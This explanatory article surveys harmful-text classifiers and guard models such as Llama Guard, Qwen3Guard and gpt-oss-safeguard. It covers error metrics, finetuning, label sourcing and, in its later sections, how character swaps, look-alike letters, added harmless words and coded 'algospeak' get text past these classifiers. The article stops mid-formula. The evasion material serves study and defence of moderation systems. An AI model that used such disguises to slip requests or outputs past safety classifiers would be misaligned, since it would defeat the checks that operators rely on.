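# Harmful-text classifiers and their finetuning against evasion

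## What is a harmful-text classifier, and what counts as an error?

A harmful-text classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to break a policy, the written rules that define which content is harmful. Social platforms run these classifiers on posts and comments, and AI companies run them on users' prompts to language models and the models' replies. The policies usually cover hate, harassment, threats, self-harm and sexual content and, for chatbots, help with weapons or crime. Many current classifiers are finetuned language models, meaning that their makers took a model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on examples with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless".

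### From a text to a decision

A spammer might post on a forum that readers have won a free phone and need only pay the delivery fee. The forum's policy forbids fraudulent offers. The classifier gives the post a score of, say, 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system flags any text that scores above the forum's threshold of 0.7, so it flags this post.

The operator decides what happens next. The system can block the post, put a warning label on it, or send it to a human reviewer, whose decision the poster may be able to appeal. A chatbot company can also pass the conversation to another model, perhaps a more cautious one.

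In practice, classifiers often give a separate score for each category of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's moderation system, which scores each text on eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus the worst kinds of the first three. An operator who wants a single number can take the highest score. Some newer classifiers derive their score from a written answer. Llama Guard, a model that Meta released in December 2023, writes "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the first word.

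The operator must pick a threshold to turn the classifier's score into a decision, and outsiders often can't see which one. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of several moderation models, points out that the decision boundary may be hidden even when the list of categories is public.

### Posts, prompts and replies

Classifiers do different jobs when they score posts on a platform, prompts to a language model, and the model's replies. Posts are speech between people, and a harmful post directly insults, threatens or defrauds its readers. A prompt is usually a request, and a request for dangerous instructions hurts nobody until something answers it. The reply provides the help. A guard model is a language model finetuned to classify prompts, replies or both.

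Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, found that existing moderation tools, such as a platform's classifier, were poorly suited to chatbots. None of the tools separated the risk posed by the user from the risk posed by the AI system. Each enforced a fixed policy that could not be adapted by finetuning, and ran on a fairly small model. In their example of the first problem, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant replies that the user should steal one from a zoo. The question is harmless but the answer falls under criminal planning, so a single verdict on the whole conversation would wrongly blame the user. Llama Guard uses one model to assess both users and assistants, and only the wording of the instruction determines which one it assesses.

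Checking replies matters most when the protected model should have refused and didn't. But the harm categories used for prompts don't always suit replies. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) has matching tests for prompts and replies, but leaves hate speech out of the reply tests. The hateful prompts were mostly statements, and the replies tended to agree with them without adding anything new, so a reply classifier had little to detect.

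### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Three ratios come out of this table, and they answer different questions:

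- **Recall** is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 80 of 125, or 64%.

A user who writes only harmless texts cares about the false positive rate. A human reviewer who checks the flagged texts notices precision, since more than a third of the flagged texts here are harmless. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are harmful, and would be much lower if harmful texts were rarer.

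Accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier gets right, is a poor measure of its quality. It is 93.5% in the table, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Real traffic is even more imbalanced. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled prompts, so a classifier that never flagged self-harm would be right about it 99.96% of the time. Many papers therefore report the F1 score, which *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, defines as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The F1 score for the table is 0.71. F1 is better than accuracy, but it still combines two kinds of error into one number, and an operator may care far more about one than the other.

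Every number in the table also depends on the threshold. Lowering it makes the classifier catch more harmful text but also block more harmless text, and raising it does the reverse. If one guard has 90% recall with a 15% false positive rate, and another has 70% recall with a 1% false positive rate, we can't tell from those figures which classifier is better. The two may have similar curves of recall against false positive rate and differ only in where their thresholds are set.

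Testers usually compare classifiers by their recall at a fixed false positive rate. They collect a set of harmless texts, raise the threshold until the classifier flags no more than, say, 1% of them, and then measure the share of harmful texts that still score above the threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that real deployments often need a rate below 1%, because a classifier that stops one harmless query in ten will drive users away.

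A classifier's recall can drop sharply when the false positive rate is fixed at a low level. Chegini and colleagues finetuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. At the default threshold of 0.5, its recall averaged 76.9% over nine datasets, with a false positive rate of 15.3%. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall was 13.8%. The drop is unusually steep because the reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, so no threshold could separate confident mistakes from correct answers. Without the reasoning step, recall at a false positive rate of 1% was 40.0%. Other designs can also lose much of their recall at low false positive rates. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that an existing guard model's recall on 105 harmful requests was 24% at a false positive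 rate of 1%, 45% at 2% and 68% at 10%.

Using the same threshold for every guard would not solve this, because a score of 0.5 means different things in different models. Researchers commonly use 0.5, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that two finetuned guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1.

Measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate requires scores, but many comparisons have only verdicts. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guards on their yes-or-no outputs and reported recall, false positive rate and F1 side by side, so each guard was compared at whatever strictness its maker chose. A false positive rate also depends on the set of harmless texts used to measure it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, one finetuned guard with a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary chatbot conversations had a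 rate of 9.4% on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### From word lists to language models

The first automatic filters were word lists. A script blocked or overwrote any text containing a string of letters that an operator had forbidden. In 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because its profanity filter found an obscene word inside the town's name. Word lists also missed text they should have blocked, since a spammer could write "fr33" instead of "free".

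Later classifiers weighed words instead of banning them. A statistical model learned from labelled examples how much each word, or short run of words or characters (an n-gram), raised the odds that a text was bad. Email spam filters worked this way, and researchers applied the method to social media. *Abusive and Threatening Language Detection in Urdu* (2021) describes a project that sorted tweets into three types using n-grams and counts of hashtags, links and syllables. Its best models couldn't distinguish hateful posts from offensive ones, probably because the same rude words appear in both and counting words discards most of the sentence around them.

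Finetuned encoders dealt with part of that. An encoder is a language model that turns each word of a text into numbers that depend on the words nearby. Google published the best-known one, BERT, in 2018, and abuse researchers took it up within a year. Seven of the ten best systems for detecting offensive language at SemEval-2019, a research competition, used it, according to *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022). *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (2025) found that BERT was still the most widely used model in the field. For years, though, the default measure of toxicity in comments was Perspective API, a public service from Google's unit Jigsaw. Jigsaw plans to end the service on December 31, 2026, and gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

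Current classifiers are finetuned large language models. Llama Guard's main novelty was to include the policy in the input. The operator supplies numbered categories, each with a plain description of what it forbids and permits, followed by the conversation to assess. The operator can rewrite these categories without retraining the model. Meta has since released several successors, and *ExpGuard* (2026) describes similar families from other developers, including Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters.

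Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including both guards and general-purpose models asked whether a text is harmful. On plain harmful prompts and replies, the best systems of each kind caught 93–96% at similarly low false positive rates, and the guards ran about five times faster. The prompt test deliberately excluded borderline texts, which may partly explain the high catch rates.

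The older methods are still in use. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) observes that running a large model over every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform. Platforms therefore tend to use small, fast models for most posts and large ones for sarcasm, cultural nuance and other unclear cases.

### Who decides what is harmful?

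The error table takes for granted that each text simply is harmful or harmless. Somebody has to decide that, and reasonable people decide differently.

Policies differ in what they count as harmful. Llama Guard's own policy has a category for guns and illegal weapons, while Perspective had no category for either these weapons or self-harm. Inan and colleagues note that even policies with the same category can differ on what it covers. The same flag can therefore be a true positive under one policy and a false positive under another.

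This makes guards hard to compare. One approach is to count a text as harmful whenever the benchmark labels it harmful, whatever policy the guard learned. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a classifier for Polish, instead graded each model against its own policy. That gives meaningful false positive rates (multilingual guards wrongly flagged about one Polish prompt in six), but it doesn't settle how the guards compare on recall. A guard with a narrow policy can have excellent recall but poor coverage. Coverage is how much of all the harm a system catches, so it also depends on which categories the policy includes and how much of the traffic the system checks.

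Whether a text is harmful also depends on context. Markov and colleagues would label "I will kill you" as violence, but concede that the same words may be acceptable in a novel. Their policy permits quoting hate speech to comment on it. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, are harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* reports that ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy forbids racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. An affectionate use of a reclaimed slur is arguably both forbidden and allowed under this policy.

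Annotators are the people or, increasingly, language models who apply the policy to examples. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three reasons annotators disagree: they may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or they may hold different values. The study found all three among 123 people who each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to rate the model's reply. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the policy didn't clearly cover. Demographic groups also differed in what they found unsafe, but this difference disappears from the labels when developers settle disagreements by majority vote, as they usually do.

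This disagreement is large enough to affect measured error rates. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons, each pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the texts. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a common dataset for guard models, and their labels matched the originals on 72.5% of the prompts. They changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A classifier that matched these annotators perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on 27.5% of the prompts if it were graded against the original labels.

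Developers can narrow the gap. Markov and colleagues wrote detailed labelling instructions, split broad categories into finer ones and held regular sessions with annotators to discuss borderline cases. These steps get annotators to apply the policy in the same way, which is very useful for training, but they don't show whether the policy is right.

### Pressure from two sides

Two problems make any policy harder to enforce. The first is evasion, where people change a harmful text so that the classifier doesn't flag it but readers still understand it. They may use obfuscation, which disguises the text's form, as in "fr33 ph0ne", or rewording, which says the same thing in other, ordinary words. For example, the forum's spammer could drop "free phone" and write that a parcel is waiting and the reader must pay a small charge to receive it.

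Operators also have to avoid false alarms. A forum member who warns others about the phone scam will probably quote it, so the warning will contain nearly all of the scam's words. With a fixed classifier, the operator can lower the threshold to catch more reworded scams, at the risk of blocking more warnings, or raise it and let more of both through. Finetuning aims to produce a classifier that scores the scam above the warning even when they share most of their words.

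## How is a language model finetuned to recognise harmful text?

Finetuning starts with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on general text. The developer gives the model a text labelled harmful or harmless, compares the model's score with the label, and adjusts the model's weights to bring the score closer to the label. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. Over many adjustments, the scores of harmful and harmless texts move apart.

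### One training step

Suppose the forum's training set includes the free-phone scam, labelled 1 for harmful, and a member's warning that quotes the scam, labelled 0 for harmless. A training step on either text has four parts:

1. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a long list of numbers that represents the whole text.
2. A final layer turns this list into one number, z. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a score p between 0 and 1.
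3. A loss function measures how far the score p is from the label y.
4. The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The usual loss function is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Since y is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero for any given text. If the model correctly gives the scam a score of 0.95, the loss is −ln(0.95) = 0.05. If it wrongly gives the warning the same score, the loss is −ln(0.05) = 3.00, nearly 60 times as large. The slope of the loss with respect to z is p − y, which is −0.05 for the scam and 0.95 for the warning. Training on the warning therefore pushes its score down 19 times as hard as training on the scam pushes its score up.

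This is why hard negatives, harmless texts that look harmful, are useful in training. Once the model scores gardening posts near 0, a thousand of them barely change it, while a few harmless posts that quote scams can change its behaviour a lot. Wrong labels can have a large effect for the same reason. If an annotator marks an obvious scam as harmless, the model's correct score counts as a confident mistake, and training pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer.

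The learning rate sets how much each update changes the weights, and developers usually keep it small so that the model doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining. For Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues used a rate of 0.000002 and made 500 updates, roughly one pass through the training data. Some developers instead freeze the original weights and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices alongside them and needs much less memory. According to *ExpGuard*, the developers of Aegis-Guard used LoRA to adapt Llama Guard to another dataset.

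The score can come from a classification head, which is a new layer added on top of the pretrained model that produces z directly. It can also come from a generative guard, which keeps the layer that predicts the next word and uses the probability of "unsafe" as the answer for its score. The guard's loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer word. This equals binary cross-entropy if the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" sum to 1.

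Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that training on a single verdict word encourages models to learn shortcuts. A model can lower its loss by relying on any feature that separates the two labels in the training data, even if it ignores the rest of the text. When they revealed prompts to existing guards a tenth at a time, the scores often jumped from low to near-certain as soon as one alarming phrase appeared.

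Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words and measures how well the model can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. It chooses the label that makes the real words more probable. Its average F1 over six benchmarks was 84.9, almost the same as the 84.8 of WildGuard, an older guard. It improved more on false alarms, correctly classifying as safe 87.9% of a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard. However, the method needs several passes over each text, and most guards still use the simpler loss.

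### One output for each category

To build OpenAI's moderation system, Markov and colleagues replaced the final layer of a small pretrained GPT model with eight small heads, one for each category, so a text can score high for both hate and violence. They found that separate heads caused less interference between categories and needed fewer parameters than one shared head with eight outputs. Classifiers built on encoders such as BERT also put heads on top of the pretrained layers.

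A single pass through a small model yields all eight scores, so this design is fast and uses little enough compute to check everything. However, it adapts poorly to policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier never receives the written policy. It has to infer the rules from what the texts labelled harmful have in common. If the forum decides to allow advertisements for second-hand phones, editing the policy document does not change the classifier. Somebody has to relabel the affected examples and retrain it.

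### A guard that reads the policy

Llama Guard was designed to avoid this retraining by taking the policy as input along with the conversation. The input also specifies the answer format, which requires the model to list the numbers of the violated categories after an "unsafe" verdict.

A model trained this way could easily ignore the policy and memorise which texts are bad. Inan and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the policy from one example to the next. In some examples, they deleted random categories that the text didn't break and kept its label. In others, they deleted every category that the text did break and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't learn, for example, that category 3 always means crime.

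Llama Guard could adapt without further training to a new policy, at least one similar to its own. Inan and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's public moderation dataset and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its original categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the input, and 0.872 when the input also included descriptions and two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856.

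Adapting a model by finetuning it on the new policy takes more work, but Llama Guard's earlier training helped there too. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts to a chatbot, Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model finetuned on all of it.

This flexibility requires a large model. Llama Guard has 7 billion parameters and must process the policy along with every text. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest Llama 2 model partly to limit the computation this takes.

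Guards of this type may not actually follow the policy they are given. *LPG* (2026) took harmful texts, removed from the policy only the rule that each text broke, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. A general 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering changed its verdict in 82% of cases. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard finetuned for custom policies, did so in only 36%, although the two models had similar F1 scores under the full policy. Finetuning had apparently taught DynaGuard to recognise texts that tend to be violations more than to apply the rules it is given. An operator who relaxes a rule therefore can't assume that a guard will stop enforcing it.

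### A model that reasons about the policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The operator supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy against posts that discuss cheating and start using it the same day, without collecting labelled examples.

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of Safety Reasoner, an in-house tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement finetuning. The model received a policy and a text, and OpenAI rewarded it when its judgement matched that of human experts. OpenAI wanted to teach the model how a policy leads to a verdict, so that it could apply policies it had never seen.

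OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdict on every policy was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures. For example, a model that is right about each of ten policies 93% of the time would get all ten right only 48% of the time if its errors were independent.

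Models still have difficulty applying long policies whose rules depend on one another. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models on policies at three levels of complexity, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score at the hardest level was less than half its score at the easier two. It did much better when the testers had already picked out the parts of the policy relevant to each rule.

Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing power in some of its recent launches, even though in some domains small classifiers first select the texts that need it. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Another drawback is that the scores cluster near 0 and 1. The design is still useful when a platform has no labels, as may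 happen with a new kind of scam.

Writing out the reasoning takes up much of a guard model's computation. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, started with a guard that writes the best innocent reading of a prompt, then the best harmful one, then a comparison. They trained a second model to replace this text with 32 learned tokens that it processes in one pass. It ran 19 times faster on single prompts, and its F1 stayed within 1.5 points of the original's in all nine tests. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that decides for each text whether to reason. On policies supplied at run time, it scored 88.2, compared with 88.8 for a general model with 26 billion parameters.

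### Where the labels come from

To create the data for Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing replies. Meta's red team, specialists in provoking bad behaviour from AI systems, then labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and replies. Only 89 of the prompts fell under self-harm and 166 under illegal weapons, so Llama Guard had few examples from which to learn those categories.

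Random sampling from real traffic makes this problem worse. Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in just 0.017% of sampled prompts, so an annotator would have to read about 6,000 prompts to find one. They used active learning instead, which means letting the current classifier help choose the texts most worth labelling. Their system scored a large random sample of production texts and selected from it in three ways:

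- at random, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic
- from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, and so were probably harmful
- from texts that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

Annotators labelled the selected texts, the developers retrained the classifier, and the cycle repeated. In an experiment with three rounds, each adding about 2,000 texts, about 40% of the selected texts were harmful, compared with 3.4% under random sampling. The share of self-harm texts rose from 0.09% to 1.85%.

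Active learning needs a working classifier to start from, and some categories stayed rare even after several rounds. Markov and colleagues filled these gaps with synthetic texts from GPT-3. They also built sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which is hateful when the subject is a group of people but harmless when it is an object such as a blanket, so the classifier can't rely on the insult alone. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, but the classifier got worse when they added a much larger set of synthetic texts without checking the labels.

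Training on labelled production texts improved the classifier most. A classifier trained on 90,000 public examples had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on production texts. Adding the synthetic examples raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.621. Public datasets consist largely of short posts, while OpenAI's users sent much longer texts.

To find wrong labels, Markov and colleagues split the training set in half and trained a model on each half. Each model then scored the other half, because it may have memorised wrong labels in the half it was trained on. The researchers flagged every text where the model disagreed with the label, then checked a random portion of these by hand. If more than 30% of the checked labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts.

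Newer guards get many of their labels from other models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as in Llama Guard's dataset. Alibaba's Qwen team had language models write prompts in contrasting pairs, such as a question about making a bomb and another about making a cake, so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of harm. Ordinary chatbots rarely write harmful replies, so the team got them from models without safety training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, which reached an F1 above 0.9 against a human-labelled sample.

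That is good agreement, but some errors remain, and the voting models may make the same mistakes because they come from one family. Developers can also generate the examples from a written list of rules, called a constitution.

### Current guards and their scores

Most of the guards released soon after Llama Guard follow its approach but use a different base model. WildGuard uses Mistral 7B, for example, and ShieldGemma uses Gemma 2. Qwen3Guard also follows this approach, but it adds a third verdict, "controversial", for texts that some policies would forbid and others allow.

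The Qwen team created the "controversial" label by using the fact that a model trained on more safe examples becomes more permissive, while one trained on more unsafe examples becomes stricter. The team split the data in half, trained a permissive and a strict model on each half, and labelled a text in the other half "controversial" when the two models disagreed. An operator can treat such texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A streaming version has a classification head that scores a reply after every token, so an operator can stop a harmful reply partway through.

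The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks and 83.9 on seven reply benchmarks. These averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which an operator couldn't know for unlabelled traffic. If one mode is used for every benchmark, the prompt average falls to about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older guard, PolyGuard. Using one mode makes little difference for replies, where strict mode alone averages 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the best older guard.

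More recent releases have more features but don't clearly improve on those scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a 4-billion-parameter guard that NVIDIA finetuned from Google's Gemma 3. It handles images and 12 languages, accepts custom policies and can reason when asked. On English text, its F1 is 0.85 for prompts and 0.83 for replies, below Qwen3Guard's 0.89 and 0.86 on the same tests. On replies in other languages, it scores 0.847, above Qwen3Guard's 0.817.

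A larger guard model isn't necessarily better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guards on 79,331 texts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard had the highest recall, 84.0%, ahead of a 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, though recall doesn't account for false alarms.

### Why a good test score says little about evasion

Developers usually test a classifier on a held-out sample, which is labelled data that they kept out of training. This shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training examples. But a random held-out sample comes from the same distribution as the training data, with the same sources, topics, phrasing and labelling policy, so the score estimates performance on more texts of the same kind. If nearly every scam in the forum's data mentions a free phone, a classifier that looks only for "free phone"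 will do well on the held-out scams too.

Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 on held-out prompts from its own dataset and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Islam and colleagues show the same pattern with one method and three training sets. The table gives the F1 of their guard on each test set:

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
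| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On every test set, the guard trained on matching data did best, by about 6 to 13 points. Part of the gap exists because the three datasets define harm slightly differently.

The drop can be far larger when the task changes. *SafePro* (2026) tested guards on harmful instructions to AI agents doing professional work. Qwen3Guard detected 10.9% of them, and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, given a policy written for the test, detected 50.5%.

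Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the classifier. Someone who is trying looks for texts that it misclassifies, which may be very rare in any held-out sample. Developers can add evasive texts to the training data, but a held-out sample of those texts covers only the kinds of evasion the developers thought to include.

Markov and colleagues' classifier had an AUPRC of 0.97 for sexual content on their public test set. To find out which words the classifier relied on, they deleted tokens from training texts for as long as its score stayed above 0.8. On average, 16 of a text's 722 characters were enough to keep the score above 0.8. Most of these fragments were harmful, but the probing also showed that the classifier was weak on typing errors and deliberately altered words.

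## Why does disguising a text get it past a classifier?

In training, a classifier learns to link certain pieces of text with the label "harmful". Obfuscation leaves the message readable but removes those pieces, or surrounds them with pieces the classifier links with harmless text. A very simple spam filter shows how this works, because its scores can be worked out by hand.

### A filter with four numbers

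Suppose the forum uses a logistic classifier. It adds up a weight for each word it recognises, plus a constant called the bias, and puts the sum z through the same sigmoid function that finetuned classifiers use. The bias is −3, "free" has a weight of 2, "prize" 2.5 and "click" 1. For a post that contains all three words:

z = −3 + 2 + 2.5 + 1 = 2.5, so p = 0.92

That is above the forum's threshold of 0.7, so the filter flags the post. Suppose the spammer misspells "prize" so that the filter doesn't recognise it. The word's 2.5 points disappear, z falls to 0, and the score is 0.50. If the spammer also adds a friendly word with a weight of −1.5, the score drops to 0.18, although readers still see the same offer.

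A finetuned language model also turns one sum into a score at the end, but it has no fixed weight for each word. Each word's contribution depends on the words around it. A misspelled "prize" after "click to claim your free" may still count as "prize", and a friendly word may not lower the score. But Markov and colleagues found that a neural classifier's decision can depend mostly on a few characters, so disguising a few words may remove most of the evidence.

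### Altered characters

If one letter of a familiar word changes, the tokenizer (the program that splits a text into tokens) may break the word into several short pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data and that the model hasn't learned to associate with harm. This can happen even when the change is invisible, because the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical on screen, but computers store them as different characters, so they produce different tokens.

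The best-known early demonstration dates from February 2017, soon after Jigsaw put a public demo of Perspective online. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting phrases from the demo page and slightly changed the spelling, punctuation or spacing of the insults. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. The researchers had no access to the model and tried changes until the score dropped. A change that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could reuse it.

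They also found the opposite error. When they inserted "not" into the phrases, so that the phrases described people as *not* being idiots, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Both errors suggest that Perspective relied on the insulting word and made little use of the rest of the sentence.

Nine phrases altered by hand can't show how common the problem is. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven hate-speech classifiers on whole test sets that they altered automatically. Five of the classifiers worked with whole words and replaced any word outside a fixed vocabulary with the same "unknown" token. Some changes to the spacing left these classifiers with nothing but unknown tokens, and their F1 scores on hateful posts fell to 0.01 or lower. The other two used short runs of characters, many of which survive a change to part of a word, and their F1 fell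 from 0.75 to about 0.55.

One classifier had learned to treat the unknown token as a sign of harmlessness. It passed 89% of the posts that were rude but not hateful because, on average, more than 40% of the words in those posts were outside its vocabulary. This made it seem unusually good at telling rude posts from hateful ones.

Gröndahl and colleagues also retested the altered phrases from 2017 on Perspective, which now scored them between 38% and 94%. Google had evidently improved the system. But combining two other kinds of change still brought all nine phrases below 40%, Perspective's cutoff for labelling a comment unlikely to be toxic.

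Newer classifiers split an unfamiliar word into smaller known pieces and use the context to work out what it means. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire et al., 2026) measured the difference this makes on phishing text messages. Under the heaviest character changes, two models based on word counts lost 95% and 99% of their F1, while two finetuned multilingual encoders lost 15% and 23%. Changes to spacing did more damage to the encoders, which lost 32% and 35%.

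The comparison isn't quite fair, because the changes to the encoders' messages targeted the words each encoder gave most attention. Untargeted changes reduced the encoders' performance by less than 3%. The test set contained only about 71 malicious messages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the two kinds of model is too wide to be due to chance.

Other tests show that encoders can fail badly too. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier result in which character changes cut the accuracy of a hate-speech classifier built on ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, from 91.8% to 13.1%. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested the same kind of encoder on a different task, detecting AI-written text. Replacing a fifth of the characters with look-alikes cut detection from 100%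 to 59%, and replacing more had almost no further effect.

Part of the difference comes from the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that those that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typing errors, because one wrong character can split a familiar word into several pieces. Tokenizers that always use small pieces split the misspelled word in much the same way as the original.

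Jigsaw took this idea further for a later version of Perspective. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model that reads bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters, and learns how to group them instead of using a fixed list of tokens. When they disguised up to half the letters in a set of comments, every model they tested got worse, but the byte-level model did best at every level of disguise. After finetuning on disguised comments, it returned to its original performance, while a similar model with an ordinary tokenizer stayed about two points below where it started.

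### Added harmless text

Adding text works differently because it leaves every harmful word in place and correctly spelled. In the logistic filter, adding one friendly word lowers the original post's score from 0.92 to 0.73, which is still above the threshold. Adding a second lowers it to 0.38.

Spammers were adding harmless words to their messages well before anyone studied the trick in hate speech, and researchers called it a "good word attack". When Gröndahl and colleagues added between 10 and 50 common English words to each hateful post, the F1 of the two character-based classifiers, which had best withstood altered spelling, fell from 0.75 to about 0.5. The F1 of one word-based network fell from 0.70 to 0.27, and to 0.15 when the added words were typical of the harmless posts in its training data.

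They argue that the weakness lies in classification itself. A classifier judges which label the text as a whole resembles more, but a post is hateful if any part of it is hateful. Adding a friendly sentence to a hateful post can therefore change its label without making it harmless. They suggest methods that look only for signs of hate, as the old word lists did.

That would stop dilution, but it would also flag the forum member's warning about the phone scam, because only the words around the quoted scam show that the post is harmless. If those words can lower the warning's score, a spammer may find words that lower the scam's score. Scoring each passage separately and taking the highest score would flag the warning too, because the quoted passage is identical to the scam.

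Large language models are probably better at telling a comment about a scam from small talk placed beside it, but researchers still treat added text as a problem. *ContiGuard* (2026) studies how to keep a toxicity classifier up to date as disguises change. Its nine kinds of disguise include adding text that confuses and adding text that lends the post false authority.

### Coded words and algospeak

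A coded word can get a text past a classifier in two ways. If the word is new, training gave the classifier no reason to link it to harm. If it is an existing word with a new meaning, training may have linked it to harmless text. Suppose the forum's spammers start calling their free phones "cupcakes". A classifier that learned the word from baking threads will treat it as a sign of a harmless post. The substitution therefore removes the evidence that "free phones" provided and adds a word that counts against any remaining signs of spam.

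Most people who write in coded language aren't spammers. Social media users adopt coded vocabulary, called algospeak, to avoid automated moderation, real or imagined. They write "unalive" for "kill" or "dead", and some called the pandemic a "panini". In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emojis or alternative phrases to get around moderation. Some users support people who self-harm and fear that a filter will flag their support as encouragement. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how Chinese political activists replace censored keywords with homophones, words that sound the same but are written differently. A classifier that treated coded language as a sign of harm would flag these people's posts too.

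Code has a cost for the writer, because readers may not understand it either. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, express the trade-off as a product:

U × (1 − D)

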